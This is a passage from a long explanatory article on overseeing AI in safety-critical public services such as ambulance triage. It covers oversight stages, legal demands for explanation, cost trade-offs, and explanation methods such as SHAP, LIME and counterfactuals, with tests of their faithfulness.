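# Overseeing AI in safety-critical public services: who must inspect the system, and what explanation does for them

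## What oversight, audit and explanation mean

Public services use artificial intelligence (AI) in work where a mistake can injure or kill people or cost them their liberty, such as driverless transport, hospital care, aviation, policing and emergency call handling. Oversight means checking such a system and how people use it. An overseer is anyone whose job is to do this, such as a regulator, an auditor, a staff member who acts on the system's output, an accident investigator or a court. Many of these systems produce outputs without making the reasons for them clear, so lawmakers and researchers have placed much hope in explanation. How much an explanation helps depends on who needs it and when they need it.

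Suppose an ambulance service has more callers than vehicles on a winter evening. An AI system processes the call-takers' notes, gives each waiting patient a risk score and lists the patients on the dispatcher's screen, highest score first. The company that built the system is its *provider*, and the ambulance service, which uses it, is its *deployer*. A 71-year-old woman with stomach pain is third on the list. An ambulance reaches her after fifty minutes, and she survives with lasting damage.

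The regulator who approved the system had to ask whether it would rank the region's callers safely, including those who speak little of the local language. An auditor would want to know whether it makes more mistakes than the company promised, and whether those mistakes affect some groups more often than others. The dispatcher had a minute or two to decide whether to follow the ranking. An accident investigator will ask what data went into the system that evening, which version was running and what the dispatcher saw. If the woman sues, a judge will have to decide whether anyone failed in a duty to her, and who. She wants to know why she waited. A list of the factors behind her score would help her and the investigator, but it could not have helped the regulator, who made the decision a year before she called.

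Real services are close to this. About 42% of US 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI, according to a survey of 740 emergency communications professionals that Carey (2026) reported in *Survey*. The respondents thought AI should start with routine tasks such as transcription and translation, and ranking patients goes well beyond those.

### Safety-critical public applications

A safety-critical public application is a use of AI in a public service or public space where an error can cost life, health or liberty. This definition is close to the one in *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021), which calls a system critical when it directly affects human well-being, life or liberty. The paper includes software that only informs an expert's decision about medical treatment or a prison sentence. The ambulance ranker is therefore still safety-critical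 even if a dispatcher makes the final decision.

European regulators treat emergency calls in much the same way. Under the EU's AI Act, a system that evaluates or classifies emergency calls is "high-risk". The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) apply the label even to a tool that flags a waiting call as life-threatening but leaves the decision to the call-taker. A tool that transcribes calls and picks out keywords is not high-risk. An error in a transcribed address can also lead to a death, so the legal category will leave out some safety-critical uses. The duties attached to the label do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved their start for stand-alone systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

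### The stages of oversight

Overseers do their work at different times and reach different kinds of decision.

| Stage | When it happens | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Before the system enters service, and again after a major change | Whether the deployer may use it, and on what conditions |
| Audit | At any time, often at intervals during service | Whether the system and its use meet a stated standard |
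| Supervision | During use, output by output | Whether to act on an output, override it or stop using the system |
| Investigation | After an accident or a near miss | What happened, and what would prevent a repeat |
| Adjudication | Once a dispute reaches a court | Who is liable, or whether a decision was lawful |

One body can work at several stages. McDermid and colleagues point out that regulators both approve systems and monitor their continued safe use, and that Britain's Health and Safety Executive investigates accidents and may also start legal proceedings. The findings at each stage still have different effects. An auditor who finds a serious fault may have no power to withdraw the system, and an investigator may establish the cause of an accident for which nobody was to blame.

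Seattle's fire department relied almost entirely on supervision. Since December 2023, software from the Danish company Corti has listened to the city's 911 medical calls and prompted dispatchers to divert some of them to a nurse line, where callers may wait hours for an ambulance. *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026) found that the department used the software without public review and without telling callers. An assistant chief answered that the dispatcher "still has the ultimate authority", but the department had no figures to share on whether callers fared better or worse. A 2024 company news release credited the technology with a 50% rise in diverted calls, which the department corrected to 32% only in May 2026.

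A dispatcher's authority over each call is a safeguard against a plainly wrong prompt, but a poor one against bias. According to EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026), a 2019 memo warned that AI might treat callers differently by accent, disability or race, and the warning was not addressed before live use began. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) observes that some kinds of discrimination show up only in aggregate, which a dispatcher taking one call at a time cannot see. Finding that discrimination is an auditor's job and requires data. City officials were only considering whether to track ambulance waits when FireRescue1 published *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* (2026) in September.

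### Why a trained model resists inspection

In conventional safety-critical software, engineers write down what the program must do, follow each safety requirement through design and code, and test the result against it. An inspector can in principle trace a line of code back to the requirement it serves.

Developers make a trained model differently, by collecting examples and running an algorithm that adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine how inputs become outputs) until its predictions fit those examples. They then measure the errors, change something and repeat until they are satisfied. Nobody writes the rules, which also makes the method useful because a trained model can handle cases that were not among its examples.

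*Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial of a real model similar to the invented ranker. The trial tested the model at two dispatch centres, on patients who needed an ambulance but not urgently. The model takes 2,367 input variables, of which 1,432 stand for words and word pairs in the dispatch staff's free-text notes and 861 for particular answers to set questions. It adds up the results of many small decision trees, each fitted during training to the errors left by the previous ones. A person can read any single tree but can't hold the whole sum in mind, and so can't point to the place where the model weighs breathlessness against fever.

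The researchers also retrained the model twice during the trial, changing only the data. An inspector who compared the program before and after would have found that the model had changed but the code had not.

Inspecting a model's internals may not help much either. McDermid and colleagues note that the features a model depends on may differ from those a person would use for the same decision. Adding noise too faint for a person to notice can change how some image classifiers label an image.

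### Explanation, transparency and interpretability

Doshi-Velez and colleagues define an explanation as a description, in terms a person can understand, of how a decision-maker reached a conclusion from particular inputs. To be useful, it should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why similar cases were decided differently, or different cases the same way. The woman with stomach pain might learn that her normal breathing and the word "cramps" did most to lower her score. She might also learn that she would have come first if the call-taker had written "collapsed", or that a neighbour with the same complaint ranked higher because one answer differed.

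Transparency means disclosing that a system exists, what it is for, and what code and data went into it. A system can be very transparent and still leave its decisions unexplained. Spangler and colleagues published their tool's source code, but a patient who read all of it would still not know why another patient got the first ambulance. It is also possible to explain a decision while disclosing little about the system. Doshi-Velez and colleagues argue that an examiner can identify the factors that mattered by varying the inputs and watching which changes alter the output, while the company keeps its code secret. But everyone needs to be told that the system exists. Seattle's callers could not have asked for an explanation of the prompt, because they had never heard of it.

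An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow its calculation directly. The National Early Warning Score, against which the Swedish researchers checked their model, is interpretable because staff add up points for breathing rate, pulse and other vital signs. For a model that people cannot read, a separate method has to compute a *post-hoc explanation*, for instance by estimating how much each input contributed. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, find it somewhat ironic that the remedy for one layer of complicated software is a second one. The explanation can also differ from what the model actually computes, and *faithfulness* means how closely the two match.

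Explanations also differ in scope. A *local explanation* concerns one output, such as the woman's third-place ranking, while a *global explanation* concerns the model as a whole. Spangler and colleagues published a modest global explanation, a list of all their input variables and how much each contributed to the model's predictions. A regulator might use the list to spot a variable that should not be in the model. The list does not explain any one patient's rank, because a factor that matters little on average may decide a particular case.

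The last distinction is one of time. McDermid and colleagues separate explanations that come before an output, together with it, and after it. A regulator who has to approve the ambulance ranker needs the first sort, and mostly in global form, since no real patient has called yet. The dispatcher needs a local one at once. In the Swedish trial, dispatchers who had the tool sent the ambulance a median of 96 seconds after starting the comparison between patients, which leaves little room for reading. (A post-hoc explanation, despite its name, can appear on the screen at the same moment as the ranking; the term refers to the separate method and has nothing to do with the clock.)

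Explaining an AI system's decision afterwards depends on records kept at the time. A doctor can usually give reasons for a diagnosis months later, even without having written them down, though Doshi-Velez and colleagues warn that people are unreliable about their own reasons. An AI system stores nothing about a decision unless somebody designed it to. With the original inputs and the version of the model that was used, investigators can reproduce the output exactly and test what would have changed it. If the provider has retrained the model since, the current version may faithfully explain a different output from the one under investigation.

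### Explanation and justification

Even if the investigators have all this, and the explanation is complete and correct, it doesn't settle whether the ranking was acceptable. McDermid and colleagues distinguish two kinds of explanation. Technical methods give descriptive explanations, which can show which features carried weight in a model and how these led to an output. Philosophers also speak of normative explanations, which give good reasons for a decision and so can justify it to the people it affects. Technical methods do not supply those reasons. A feature has its weight because it helped the model predict well in training, but only the people who chose the prediction target and the training data can say why those were the right choices.

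The Swedish model contains such a choice. "Need for an ambulance" is not something that a database records, so the researchers had the model predict four things in its place:

- an abnormal finding when the crew first examines the patient
- transport to hospital with lights and sirens
- treatment by the crew before arrival at hospital
- admission to hospital within 72 hours, or death within 30 days

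Spangler and colleagues combined the four predictions in the ratio 4:2:1:1. An explanation could accurately show that a patient came second because an abnormal first examination was unlikely, but not why that outcome should count four times as much as admission or death. Spangler and colleagues say that these weights made the score behave much like the established early warning score, and that their choice of outcomes rested largely on clinical judgement. Another clinician could dispute these choices, and further analysis of the model would not settle the disagreement.

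Test results are also part of the justification. In the trial, the first ambulance went to the patient with the worst early warning score in 68.3% of cases with the tool and 62.5% without it, while random choice would have given 55.7%. This is some reason to use the tool, but a weak one, because the researchers say that changing the random seed used to fill in missing data can change whether the result is statistically significant. Better evidence is scarce. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, a 2026 scoping review, lists five studies of dispatch support, only one of which was a prospective randomised trial. Such evidence can support a system without explaining any of its outputs, but Doshi-Velez and colleagues add that it cannot settle who was to blame for a particular output.

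Where a rule already forbids a factor, an explanation may be all a court needs, because it only has to show that the rule was broken. If a lender's system refuses an applicant but would have accepted the same person with a different race on the form, Doshi-Velez and colleagues consider that a sufficient answer in law to whether race played an improper part. Few such rules say how an ambulance service should weigh pain against age, or a likely admission against a likely death, so the people who set the weights have to justify them.

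People who receive an explanation can easily mistake a fact about the model for a fact about the world. Martens and colleagues separate "why did the system deny me credit", a question about the model, from "why am I not credit-worthy", a question about the world. A model may predict well from factors that correlate with an outcome but don't cause it. The woman in the example could learn why the system scored her low and take that as proof that she needed an ambulance less than the others did. Martens and colleagues fear that explanations will in this way create an illusion of accountability while the real reasons for a decision remain unexamined.

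In Seattle, some of those reasons lie outside the software. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Beekman that a person whom the system wrongly routes away from 911 "has a right to know how it happened". A faithful account of Corti's prompt would explain part of what happened, but not why the caller then waited for hours. The wait was possible because the nurse line is exempt from the arrival times that the city normally requires of its ambulance contractor. Only the officials who agreed to that exemption can explain why they did.

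## Working out which explanation each overseer needs

A law or a contract can require an AI system to be "explainable" yet give its developers little idea of what to build. Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, trace the first attempt to define the requirement to Köhl and colleagues, who proposed in 2019 that a system must be explainable for a particular group, in a particular context, with respect to a particular aspect of the thing explained. Someone has to specify all three before choosing a method, and the dispatcher, the regulator and the woman who waited fifty minutes would each specify them differently.

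### A procedure in five steps

For oversight, the blanks come down to five steps, which are easiest to take in this order:

1. Name the overseer.
2. State the decision that the overseer has to make.
3. Find out how much time the overseer has.
4. Settle the scope: the data, the whole model or one output.
5. Ask what evidence would change the decision.

Step one needs a more specific term than "user". *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (Mansi, Karusala and Riedl, 2025) distinguishes between decision makers such as doctors, decision subjects such as patients, and the lawyers who represent either. More documents alone may not help the lawyers. The paper cites a study of public defenders who had performance evaluations of forensic software but still struggled to build a case against it, partly because they found it hard to understand how such tools are made and used. Companies have a commercial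 reason to give doctors useful explanations but much less reason to do the same for patients, so a provider that lists the audiences on its own may well leave some out.

According to *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026), an operator has to decide whether to rely on a claim, challenge it or escalate it, while an auditor wants to know whether they can reconstruct what the system did without privileged access from the vendor. Some explanations serve a decision made much later. Mansi and colleagues call information "legally actionable" if someone could use it in a legal claim even though it contains no law itself, as with a doctor's notes. A dispatcher's one-line reason for overriding the ranking would qualify, so the screen needs a text field for it.

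Time can rule out an otherwise good explanation. Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, imagine a semi-autonomous car that does not slow for a cyclist. To step in, the driver needs to know only that the car has failed to recognise the cyclist. A crash investigator needs a detailed record of the car's decision-making, which would have overwhelmed the driver. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026), which draws on scenario-based interviews with 16 people in the nuclear field, warns that even in normal operation too much detail can delay operators at a critical moment. Explanations also take time to compute, and the bank fraud detector in *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) has 200 milliseconds to score a transaction and explain the score.

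People tend to want the scope of an explanation to include the data as well as the model. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) reviews studies in which people wanted to know how each input relates to the outcome, how it was measured and what values it can take. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2026) distinguishes explanations of how a model used its inputs from explanations of how training produced the model. If a military system mistakes a turtle for a weapon, a map of the pixels that mattered helps explain that one mistake, but an explanation that covers the training data may suggest where else the system will make it.

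At step five, the overseer weighs an explanation against test results, and sometimes the explanation adds something to them. McDermid and colleagues trained two neural networks to predict when intensive-care patients were ready to come off a ventilator. Their accuracies were 86.5% and 87.1%, which gives a regulator little reason to prefer either. An explanation method then showed that the first network gave almost no weight to age and gender, while the second gave them more. The researchers warn that this doesn't prove the first network is less biased, since hiding such characteristics from a model rarely removes the risk of bias. But the regulator can use the difference to decide what to test next.

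### Matching stakeholders to methods

McDermid and colleagues also filled in most of these steps for six kinds of stakeholder. In their table, KernelSHAP, TreeSHAP, DeepLIFT and permutation importance are methods that estimate how much each input matters. A counterfactual is a similar case that gets a different output. Adversarial examples are inputs altered slightly to make the model fail, and influential instances are the training cases that most affected the model.

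| Stakeholder | Purpose | Timing | What needs explaining | Candidate methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator approving a system | Confidence, compliance | Before deployment | Data and model as a whole | Interpretable models, adversarial examples, influential instances |
| Accident investigator | Clarity, compliance, continual improvement | After the incident | Data, whole model and the output in question | Permutation importance, TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP, counterfactuals |
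| Service provider | Confidence, compliance, continual improvement | Before deployment | Data and model as a whole | Interpretable models, adversarial examples, influential instances |
| End user, such as a driver | Challenge, consent and control | With the output | The output | KernelSHAP, DeepLIFT, interpretable models |
| Expert user, such as a clinician | Confidence, consent and control, challenge | With the output | Data, whole model and the output | Interpretable models, counterfactuals, permutation importance |
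| Recipient, such as a patient | Challenge | With the output | The output and the data behind it | KernelSHAP, DeepLIFT, interpretable models |

The researchers drew the purposes from their "first-hand experience" with developers, industry and regulators. They present the link between purpose and explanation as a hypothesis, ask for empirical studies to test it, and call the table illustrative.

Some entries look doubtful even without a study. The paper describes adversarial examples and influential instances less as explanations than as tools for making a model more robust during training, yet these are two of the three methods it suggests for regulators. Courts appear only in a footnote, and an organisation that buys and runs a system, as the ambulance service does, has no row of its own. The investigator's row is open to a more serious objection. Sheh and Monteath argue that forensic and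 compliance work needs the model's true decision process, because a post-hoc account may fit the model's behaviour but have little to do with the underlying fault. KernelSHAP gives a post-hoc account, so an investigator can use it to find leads but should confirm them by rerunning the model.

There are still few empirical studies. Sporsem and colleagues cite a recent review of 30 practices for setting explanation requirements, which found that developers had not evaluated most of them in real projects. Their own study followed a Norwegian team for 18 months as it built a tool that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. The team tried several technical explanation methods, but none satisfied the clinicians. The clinicians were satisfied with a simple graph of the prediction because they could compare it with their own assessment of the child. This suggests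 that developers should watch overseers at work before choosing an explanation method. But the study involved only three clinicians and nine infants, and the hospital let the team show a prediction only after the clinicians had decided on further treatment. The study could therefore show that the clinicians came to trust the tool, but not that it improved their decisions.

### When the law demands an explanation

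People do not have to explain every decision they make, since explaining takes time that they could spend on something else. Doshi-Velez and colleagues identify three conditions under which society expects an explanation, and find the same pattern in American law:

- Someone acted on the decision, and it affected another person.
- It would be useful to know whether the decision was wrong, usually because the injured person could then obtain compensation.
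- There is some reason to suspect an error, such as an unsuitable input, a baffling result or a decision-maker with a motive to cheat.

The woman with stomach pain easily meets the first condition, and she meets the second if she can claim damages or the service can correct its ranking. Her long wait may be enough to meet the third, because people require less suspicion when an injury is serious.

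Beyond this pattern, the law varies in when it requires an explanation. A judge has to explain a criminal sentence, but nobody can compel a jury to explain a verdict. An American agency must give public reasons for a new policy, but courts usually presume that the agency's individual decisions are correct. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer must pay for injuries caused by a badly designed product, whatever its reasons for the design. An overseer should therefore check whether an explanation could affect the legal outcome before paying for one.

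Where the law requires an explanation, Doshi-Velez and colleagues find that it takes a fairly constant form, stating whether and how certain factors affected the result. They make this measurable by comparing two predictions. The AI system turns an input *x* into a prediction *ŷ*, and a separate explanation rule turns the same *x* into a prediction *ỹ*. The explanation is locally faithful if *ỹ* still matches *ŷ* when *x* changes slightly. An inspector can count how often they differ, and a regulator could require faithful explanations in a stated share of cases instead of all of them.

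This works best if lawmakers name the relevant factors in advance. In a lawsuit the parties often discover them afterwards, and a system cannot refine its account on request as a witness can. If nobody recorded callers' ages, nobody can find out which inputs stand in for age.

### Weighing the costs

Beaudouin and colleagues add a test of whether an explanation is worth having. Their method has three steps. The first is to describe the context, meaning the audience, the possible harm, the applicable law and the operational need. The next is to examine the technical tools available, and the last is to choose the global and local explanations whose benefits to society most exceed their costs. They list seven costs:

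- *Design.* Engineers have to build the explanation function in, and no single approach suits every application.
- *Accuracy.* A demand for explanation can push people towards a weaker model. Banks cite it as one reason for not adopting better detectors of criminal money, although existing controls lead to the seizure of less than 1% of it.
- *Decision logs.* Storage is expensive. One proposed recorder for autonomous vehicles would hold only the last three hours of driving.
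- *Trade secrets.* Forced disclosure interferes with a company's property and may hurt small competitors most.
- *Conflict with other policies.* A full account of a fraud detector would help fraudsters to evade it.
- *Future flexibility.* Anyone who gives a reason is implicitly bound to apply it next time, even if the circumstances differ.
- *Innovation.* Another compliance task can delay a product.

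Keeping logs can also conflict with privacy. Passport gates in Europe that compare faces generally should not keep the images or the reasons for a failed match. Without these records, a rejected traveller cannot learn why the match failed, and nobody can easily check whether the gates reject people with certain skin colours more often.

Explanations bring more benefit when a system could do more harm, so a system that can kill justifies explanations that would be excessive for a film recommender. Few of the benefits and drawbacks can be measured in money, and Beaudouin and colleagues suggest scoring them low, medium or high. These scores make the trade-offs visible, but they can't show whether one medium benefit outweighs two medium drawbacks. It also matters who does the scoring, because the provider pays for the design while patients and investigators get most of the benefit. Doshi-Velez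 and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that there was little data on what explanations cost, which is a reason to be wary of a provider who says they are too expensive but gives no figures.

### Can anyone meet the demand for reasons?

An explanation could pass the cost test and still be the wrong kind for a court. Reed, Grieman and Early (2021), in *Non-Asimov Explanations Regulating AI through Transparency*, argue that courts and regulators want an account of the decision-maker's reasoning. When a doctor misdiagnoses a patient, a court asks what she noticed, what she ignored and what she was thinking, and compares her answer with what a doctor ought to have done. The paper calls this kind of account, when expected from a machine, an "Asimov explanation", after the novelist whose robots reason in ways that people can retell. A neural network has no motives, and its patterns may not translate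 into steps a person can understand. A regulator who required such an account before approving a system would therefore often be prohibiting it.

Reed and colleagues then work through an invented crash, with a more hopeful result than their premise suggests. A driverless car classifies a pedestrian as a plastic bag, with probability 0.82, and does not slow down. After receiving more sensor data, it reclassifies the object as a person, with probability 0.91, but brakes too late. A human driver in the same crash might say that the pedestrian's dark coat was flapping and looked like a rubbish bag. The two accounts share their main elements, but the car's is more detailed and includes probabilities, while the driver's sounds definite but depends on memory. A civil court would in any case decide only whether the driver's version was more likely true than not.

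The example makes machines look easier to explain than some would be. The invented car decides when to brake using a formula that weights sonar at 0.6 and lidar (laser ranging) at 0.4, which any investigator could read. A single neural network that turned camera images directly into braking would contain no such formula.

The best reply to Reed and colleagues is that the law often requires less than a narrative. If Doshi-Velez and colleagues are right, a court mainly needs to know which factors mattered, and an expert can find this out by varying the inputs. But Mansi and colleagues report studies in which judges did not find counterfactual explanations intuitive, so an expert witness would still have to turn the results into a narrative. Reed and colleagues accept that a person can do this. After an accident, the factual part of the demand therefore looks achievable if the records exist.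 Before approval, there is no single event to narrate, and Reed and colleagues' own suggestion seems better. They propose studying the failures that occurred in training as if they were real accidents, and adding evidence on safety and reliability.

The remaining question is what ought to have happened. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, Górski (2026) argues from credit scoring that a legal right to an explanation has to include a legal justification, and that disclosing only the technical account creates a "regulatory fiction" of compliance. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) proposes methods built on arguments as a technical remedy, hypothesizing that they suit law best. But a system might produce a sound legal argument that had no influence on its output, so someone would still have to check the argument's faithfulness.

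In *What goes into an explanation?*, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), includes the reasons for a decision, who is responsible, what data was used, and what the organisation did about fairness, safety and impact. The organisation's staff can answer most of these questions from good records of their own choices, without any special method for explaining models.

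*Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) concludes from five American and European cases that researchers' methods for explaining models are often too complex for understaffed regulators to evaluate, too uncertain for a pass-or-fail rule and too narrow to cover a whole system. Different methods can give conflicting explanations of the same model, and data scientists have no reliable way to choose between them. In 2022 the US consumer finance regulator warned lenders that explanations based on approximate models might not be accurate enough to meet the law on credit refusals. In 2019 Idaho's legislators opened the records behind pretrial risk tools to public inspection. This required little technical knowledge from the legislators, but it left the inspection to outsiders.

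*Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* includes the case of American bank regulators, whose 2011 guidance asked banks to let independent and influential staff challenge a model at every stage. Under such guidance an explanation can be one piece of evidence among several, so its uncertainty matters less than it would in a pass-or-fail test. The paper also recommends technical standards, and rules that specify the audience and goal of each explanation. The banks' approach may not transfer easily to an ambulance service, which is unlikely to employ a separate team of modellers. A regional or national body could perhaps challenge the models for several services at once.

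### The ambulance system worked through

The regulator of the ambulance ranker has months to decide and needs to understand the data and the whole model. A high error rate among callers who speak little of the local language would change the decision. Tests on past calls can reveal this, and the regulator can use a list of influential variables to help choose which calls to test. The auditor checks for a similar problem in the system in use, but can do so only if the service has recorded callers' languages.

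The dispatcher has a minute or two to consider one ranking. She is most likely to change her mind because of information that she has and the model lacks, such as how the woman sounded on the phone. Her screen should therefore show the two or three inputs that lowered the score most, and flag any question that the call-taker never asked. A fuller display of evidence for and against each patient would take more mental effort, and Sporsem and colleagues describe that approach as suited to experts who have time to explore.

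The investigator can spend weeks on the same ranking and needs a log to rerun it from. A court would want the results of the rerun too, along with the officials' reasons for the weights they chose. The woman needs a short account she can check for mistakes, and the name of someone who can review her case.

The log serves the investigator, the court and the woman. It takes up storage and reduces privacy somewhat because it holds health data, but typed notes need far less room than a car's sensor readings. The dispatcher's display takes a few seconds of attention on every ranking. If the service could have only the log or the display, it should choose the log, since nobody can create it after the event.

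| Overseer or affected person | Question | Explanation | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Will it rank the region's callers safely? | Global account of data and model | Tests on past calls, by language and other groups |
| Auditor | Does it meet the promised standard for everyone? | Global account, plus samples of single rankings | Error rates by group, from live records |
| Dispatcher | Should I follow this ranking? | Two or three main inputs, and any missing ones | The call itself, and training on known weaknesses |
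| Investigator | What happened, and could it recur? | Local account checked by rerunning the model, and a link to training data | Logs, model version, screen contents, interviews |
| Court | Did anyone fail in a duty? | The factors that mattered, as an expert presents them | Officials' reasons for the design, and the expected standard of care |
| Patient | Why did I wait, and was it a mistake? | Plain account of her own ranking and its inputs | Ambulance availability that evening, and a human review |

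## Producing an explanation and checking it against the model

The dispatcher's screen should show the two or three inputs that lowered a patient's score most. Software can pick these inputs by several methods, which give different results for the same patient. An overseer needs to know what a method measures before judging whether its result is right.

### What the main methods compute

The explanation of an interpretable model is the calculation itself. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, and a decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests. The weights of a linear model give a rough ranking of its inputs, though McDermid and colleagues add that the inputs must be on similar scales. For example, a model that measures age in years gives it a tenth of the weight that the same model would if it used decades, but both versions produce the same result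 for every patient.

Other models need a separate explanation method. One of the simplest is *permutation importance*, which shuffles the values of one input, such as patients' ages, across all the records in a dataset and measures how much worse the model's predictions become.

*LIME* (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains a model's output for one case at a time. It makes many altered copies of a patient's record, collects the model's output for each copy, and fits a simple model, often a linear one, to those outputs. The weights of the simple model are the explanation. LIME relies on some simple model being able to imitate the complicated one for records similar to that patient's.

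*Gradient methods* measure how fast the output changes as each input changes slightly. For an image, they can produce a saliency map that highlights the pixels with the most influence. A plain gradient describes only tiny changes, so Integrated Gradients averages the gradients along a path from a baseline, such as an all-black image, to the actual input. These methods usually need access to the model's internals, which an outside auditor may not have.

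*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines a *counterfactual* as the smallest change to the inputs that alters the model's decision. Several changes may tie for smallest, and practical software may miss them because it searches by rules of thumb.

| Method | Question it answers | Likely misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable model | How does the model calculate its outputs? | The weights show what causes illness |
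| Permutation importance | How much does the model's accuracy depend on this input? | An input with a low score matters to nobody |
| LIME | Which simple model imitates this one near this case? | The simple model also fits other cases |
| Shapley values | How much of the difference from a baseline does each input get? | Raising an input with positive credit raises the output |
| Gradient map | Which inputs change the output fastest? | Large changes work like small ones |
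| Counterfactual | What small change would have altered the result? | A bigger change in the same direction would too |

### A Shapley calculation

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a widely used explanation method, divides a model's output among its inputs in the same way.

Suppose the ambulance model has only two inputs, breathlessness (A) and collapse (B). It gives a risk score of 0.10 to a patient with neither, 0.30 to one with only A, 0.20 to one with only B and 0.60 to one with both. A patient with both therefore scores 0.50 more than a patient with neither.

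This rise can be divided between the symptoms by adding them one at a time, in each possible order. Breathlessness adds 0.20 if it comes first (from 0.10 to 0.30) and 0.40 if it comes second (from 0.20 to 0.60), so its credit is the average, 0.30. The collapse adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.30 if it comes second, so its credit is 0.20. The two credits add up to the full rise of 0.50.

On their own, the symptoms would have added only 0.20 and 0.10. The other 0.20 arises because they occur together. The method splits it equally by convention, since nothing in the model assigns half of the joint effect to either symptom.

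For any number of inputs, the formula is:

$$\Phi_j(x)=\sum_{J\subseteq[d]\setminus j}\frac{|J|!\,(d-|J|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(J\cup j,x)-v(J,x)\bigr)$$

Here $\Phi_j(x)$ is the credit of input $j$ for patient $x$, and $d$ is the number of inputs. The set $J$ runs through every set of the other inputs. The term $v(J,x)$ is the model's average output when the inputs in $J$ keep the patient's values and the rest take values from background data. The fraction is the share of input orderings in which exactly the inputs in $J$ come before $j$. With two inputs, this share is always one half.

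The number of sets doubles with every extra input. The Swedish dispatch model has 2,367 inputs, which makes too many sets to evaluate one by one. KernelSHAP estimates the credits for any model with a weighted regression. TreeSHAP is faster but works only on tree-based models, such as the Swedish one.

The credits also depend on the background data, or baseline. The next table explains the same patient's score of 0.60 against three baselines.

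| Baseline | Average score | Credit for breathlessness | Credit for collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with neither symptom | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Patients who are all breathless, none collapsed | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Patients of whom half are breathless, none collapsed | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

Breathlessness is the main reason the patient scores higher than someone with neither symptom, but it does not explain why she scores higher than other breathless people. Both explanations are correct but use different baselines, so a provider should state the baseline next to the credits. The woman who waited fifty minutes wants to know why others went before her, so the best baseline for her would be the other patients in that evening's queue.

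### Two networks with nearly the same accuracy

A regulator can use such credits to learn whether similarly accurate models rely on different inputs. McDermid and colleagues trained two ventilator networks on 1,839 intensive-care admissions and tested them on another 231. The networks were almost equally accurate, but DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference input, revealed that they differed in their use of age and gender. It also showed that the network which made little use of age and gender relied more on the depth of the patient's breaths and the ventilator's mode, which clinicians would normally consider.

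From this a regulator may infer that the networks are not interchangeable. The regulator could reasonably ask the provider of the network that uses age why age matters and whether the network makes more mistakes with older patients. A network may agree with clinical habit without being safer, and may give age a low weight without being fair. The regulator would get better evidence by comparing error rates by age group and by rerunning both networks on the same admissions with only the age changed.

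Models that make nearly the same predictions form a *Rashomon set*, even if they work differently inside. In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) argue that a good explanation should reveal these differences, and that common ways of grading explanations hide them. Suppose one linear model gives two inputs the weights 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.5 and 0.3. Grading explanations only on the order and sign of the weights will favour the same explanation for both models. A regulator who relied on such grades to compare two ambulance rankers could miss a real difference in how much each depends on age.

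### Testing faithfulness and stability

Software can produce an unfaithful explanation without anyone intending it. Martens and colleagues describe a credit refusal that cites "employment stability" when the model does not use it. An inspector seldom has a correct explanation to compare with, so tests of faithfulness are indirect.

The most common way to check an explanation against the model is to alter the inputs listed as important in the explanation and see whether the output changes a lot, then alter the unimportant inputs and see whether the output hardly changes. Another test is to retrain the model without the inputs listed as important, which takes more computation and requires the training data.

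Tests that check an explanation by altering the model's inputs can create patients who could not exist, such as a 90-year-old in labour. A model may behave strangely on such records and sensibly on real ones, so the test can give a good explanation a low score, and a dishonest provider can exploit the difference in behaviour. Rawal and colleagues therefore test only on real records. Their method, AXE, takes the inputs that an explanation ranks highest, finds the recorded cases most similar to the case being explained on those inputs alone, and checks whether the model's outputs for those cases predict its output for the case being explained. On ten models altered to conceal their use of race or gender, AXE always rated the true explanation higher. A test that altered important inputs failed on three of the ten, and one that altered unimportant inputs failed on seven.

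AXE could also give a high grade to an explanation that names a feature the model doesn't use. This can happen when two features, such as breathing rate and reported breathlessness, nearly always go together, because either one will then predict the model's output.

Stability is easier to measure. At a minimum, an inspector can run the method twice, since Martens and colleagues note that approximate SHAP can list different "important" inputs under two random seeds. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, tested how well explanations of text models withstand small edits to the text. Their procedure would suit call-takers' hurried notes:

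1. Delete one word at a time, and record how far the model's confidence in its original answer drops.
2. Treat the word with the largest drop as the main reason.
3. Alter the text with typing errors, missing or reordered words, synonyms, or a translation into German and back.
4. Repeat the first two steps, and count how often the main reason changes.

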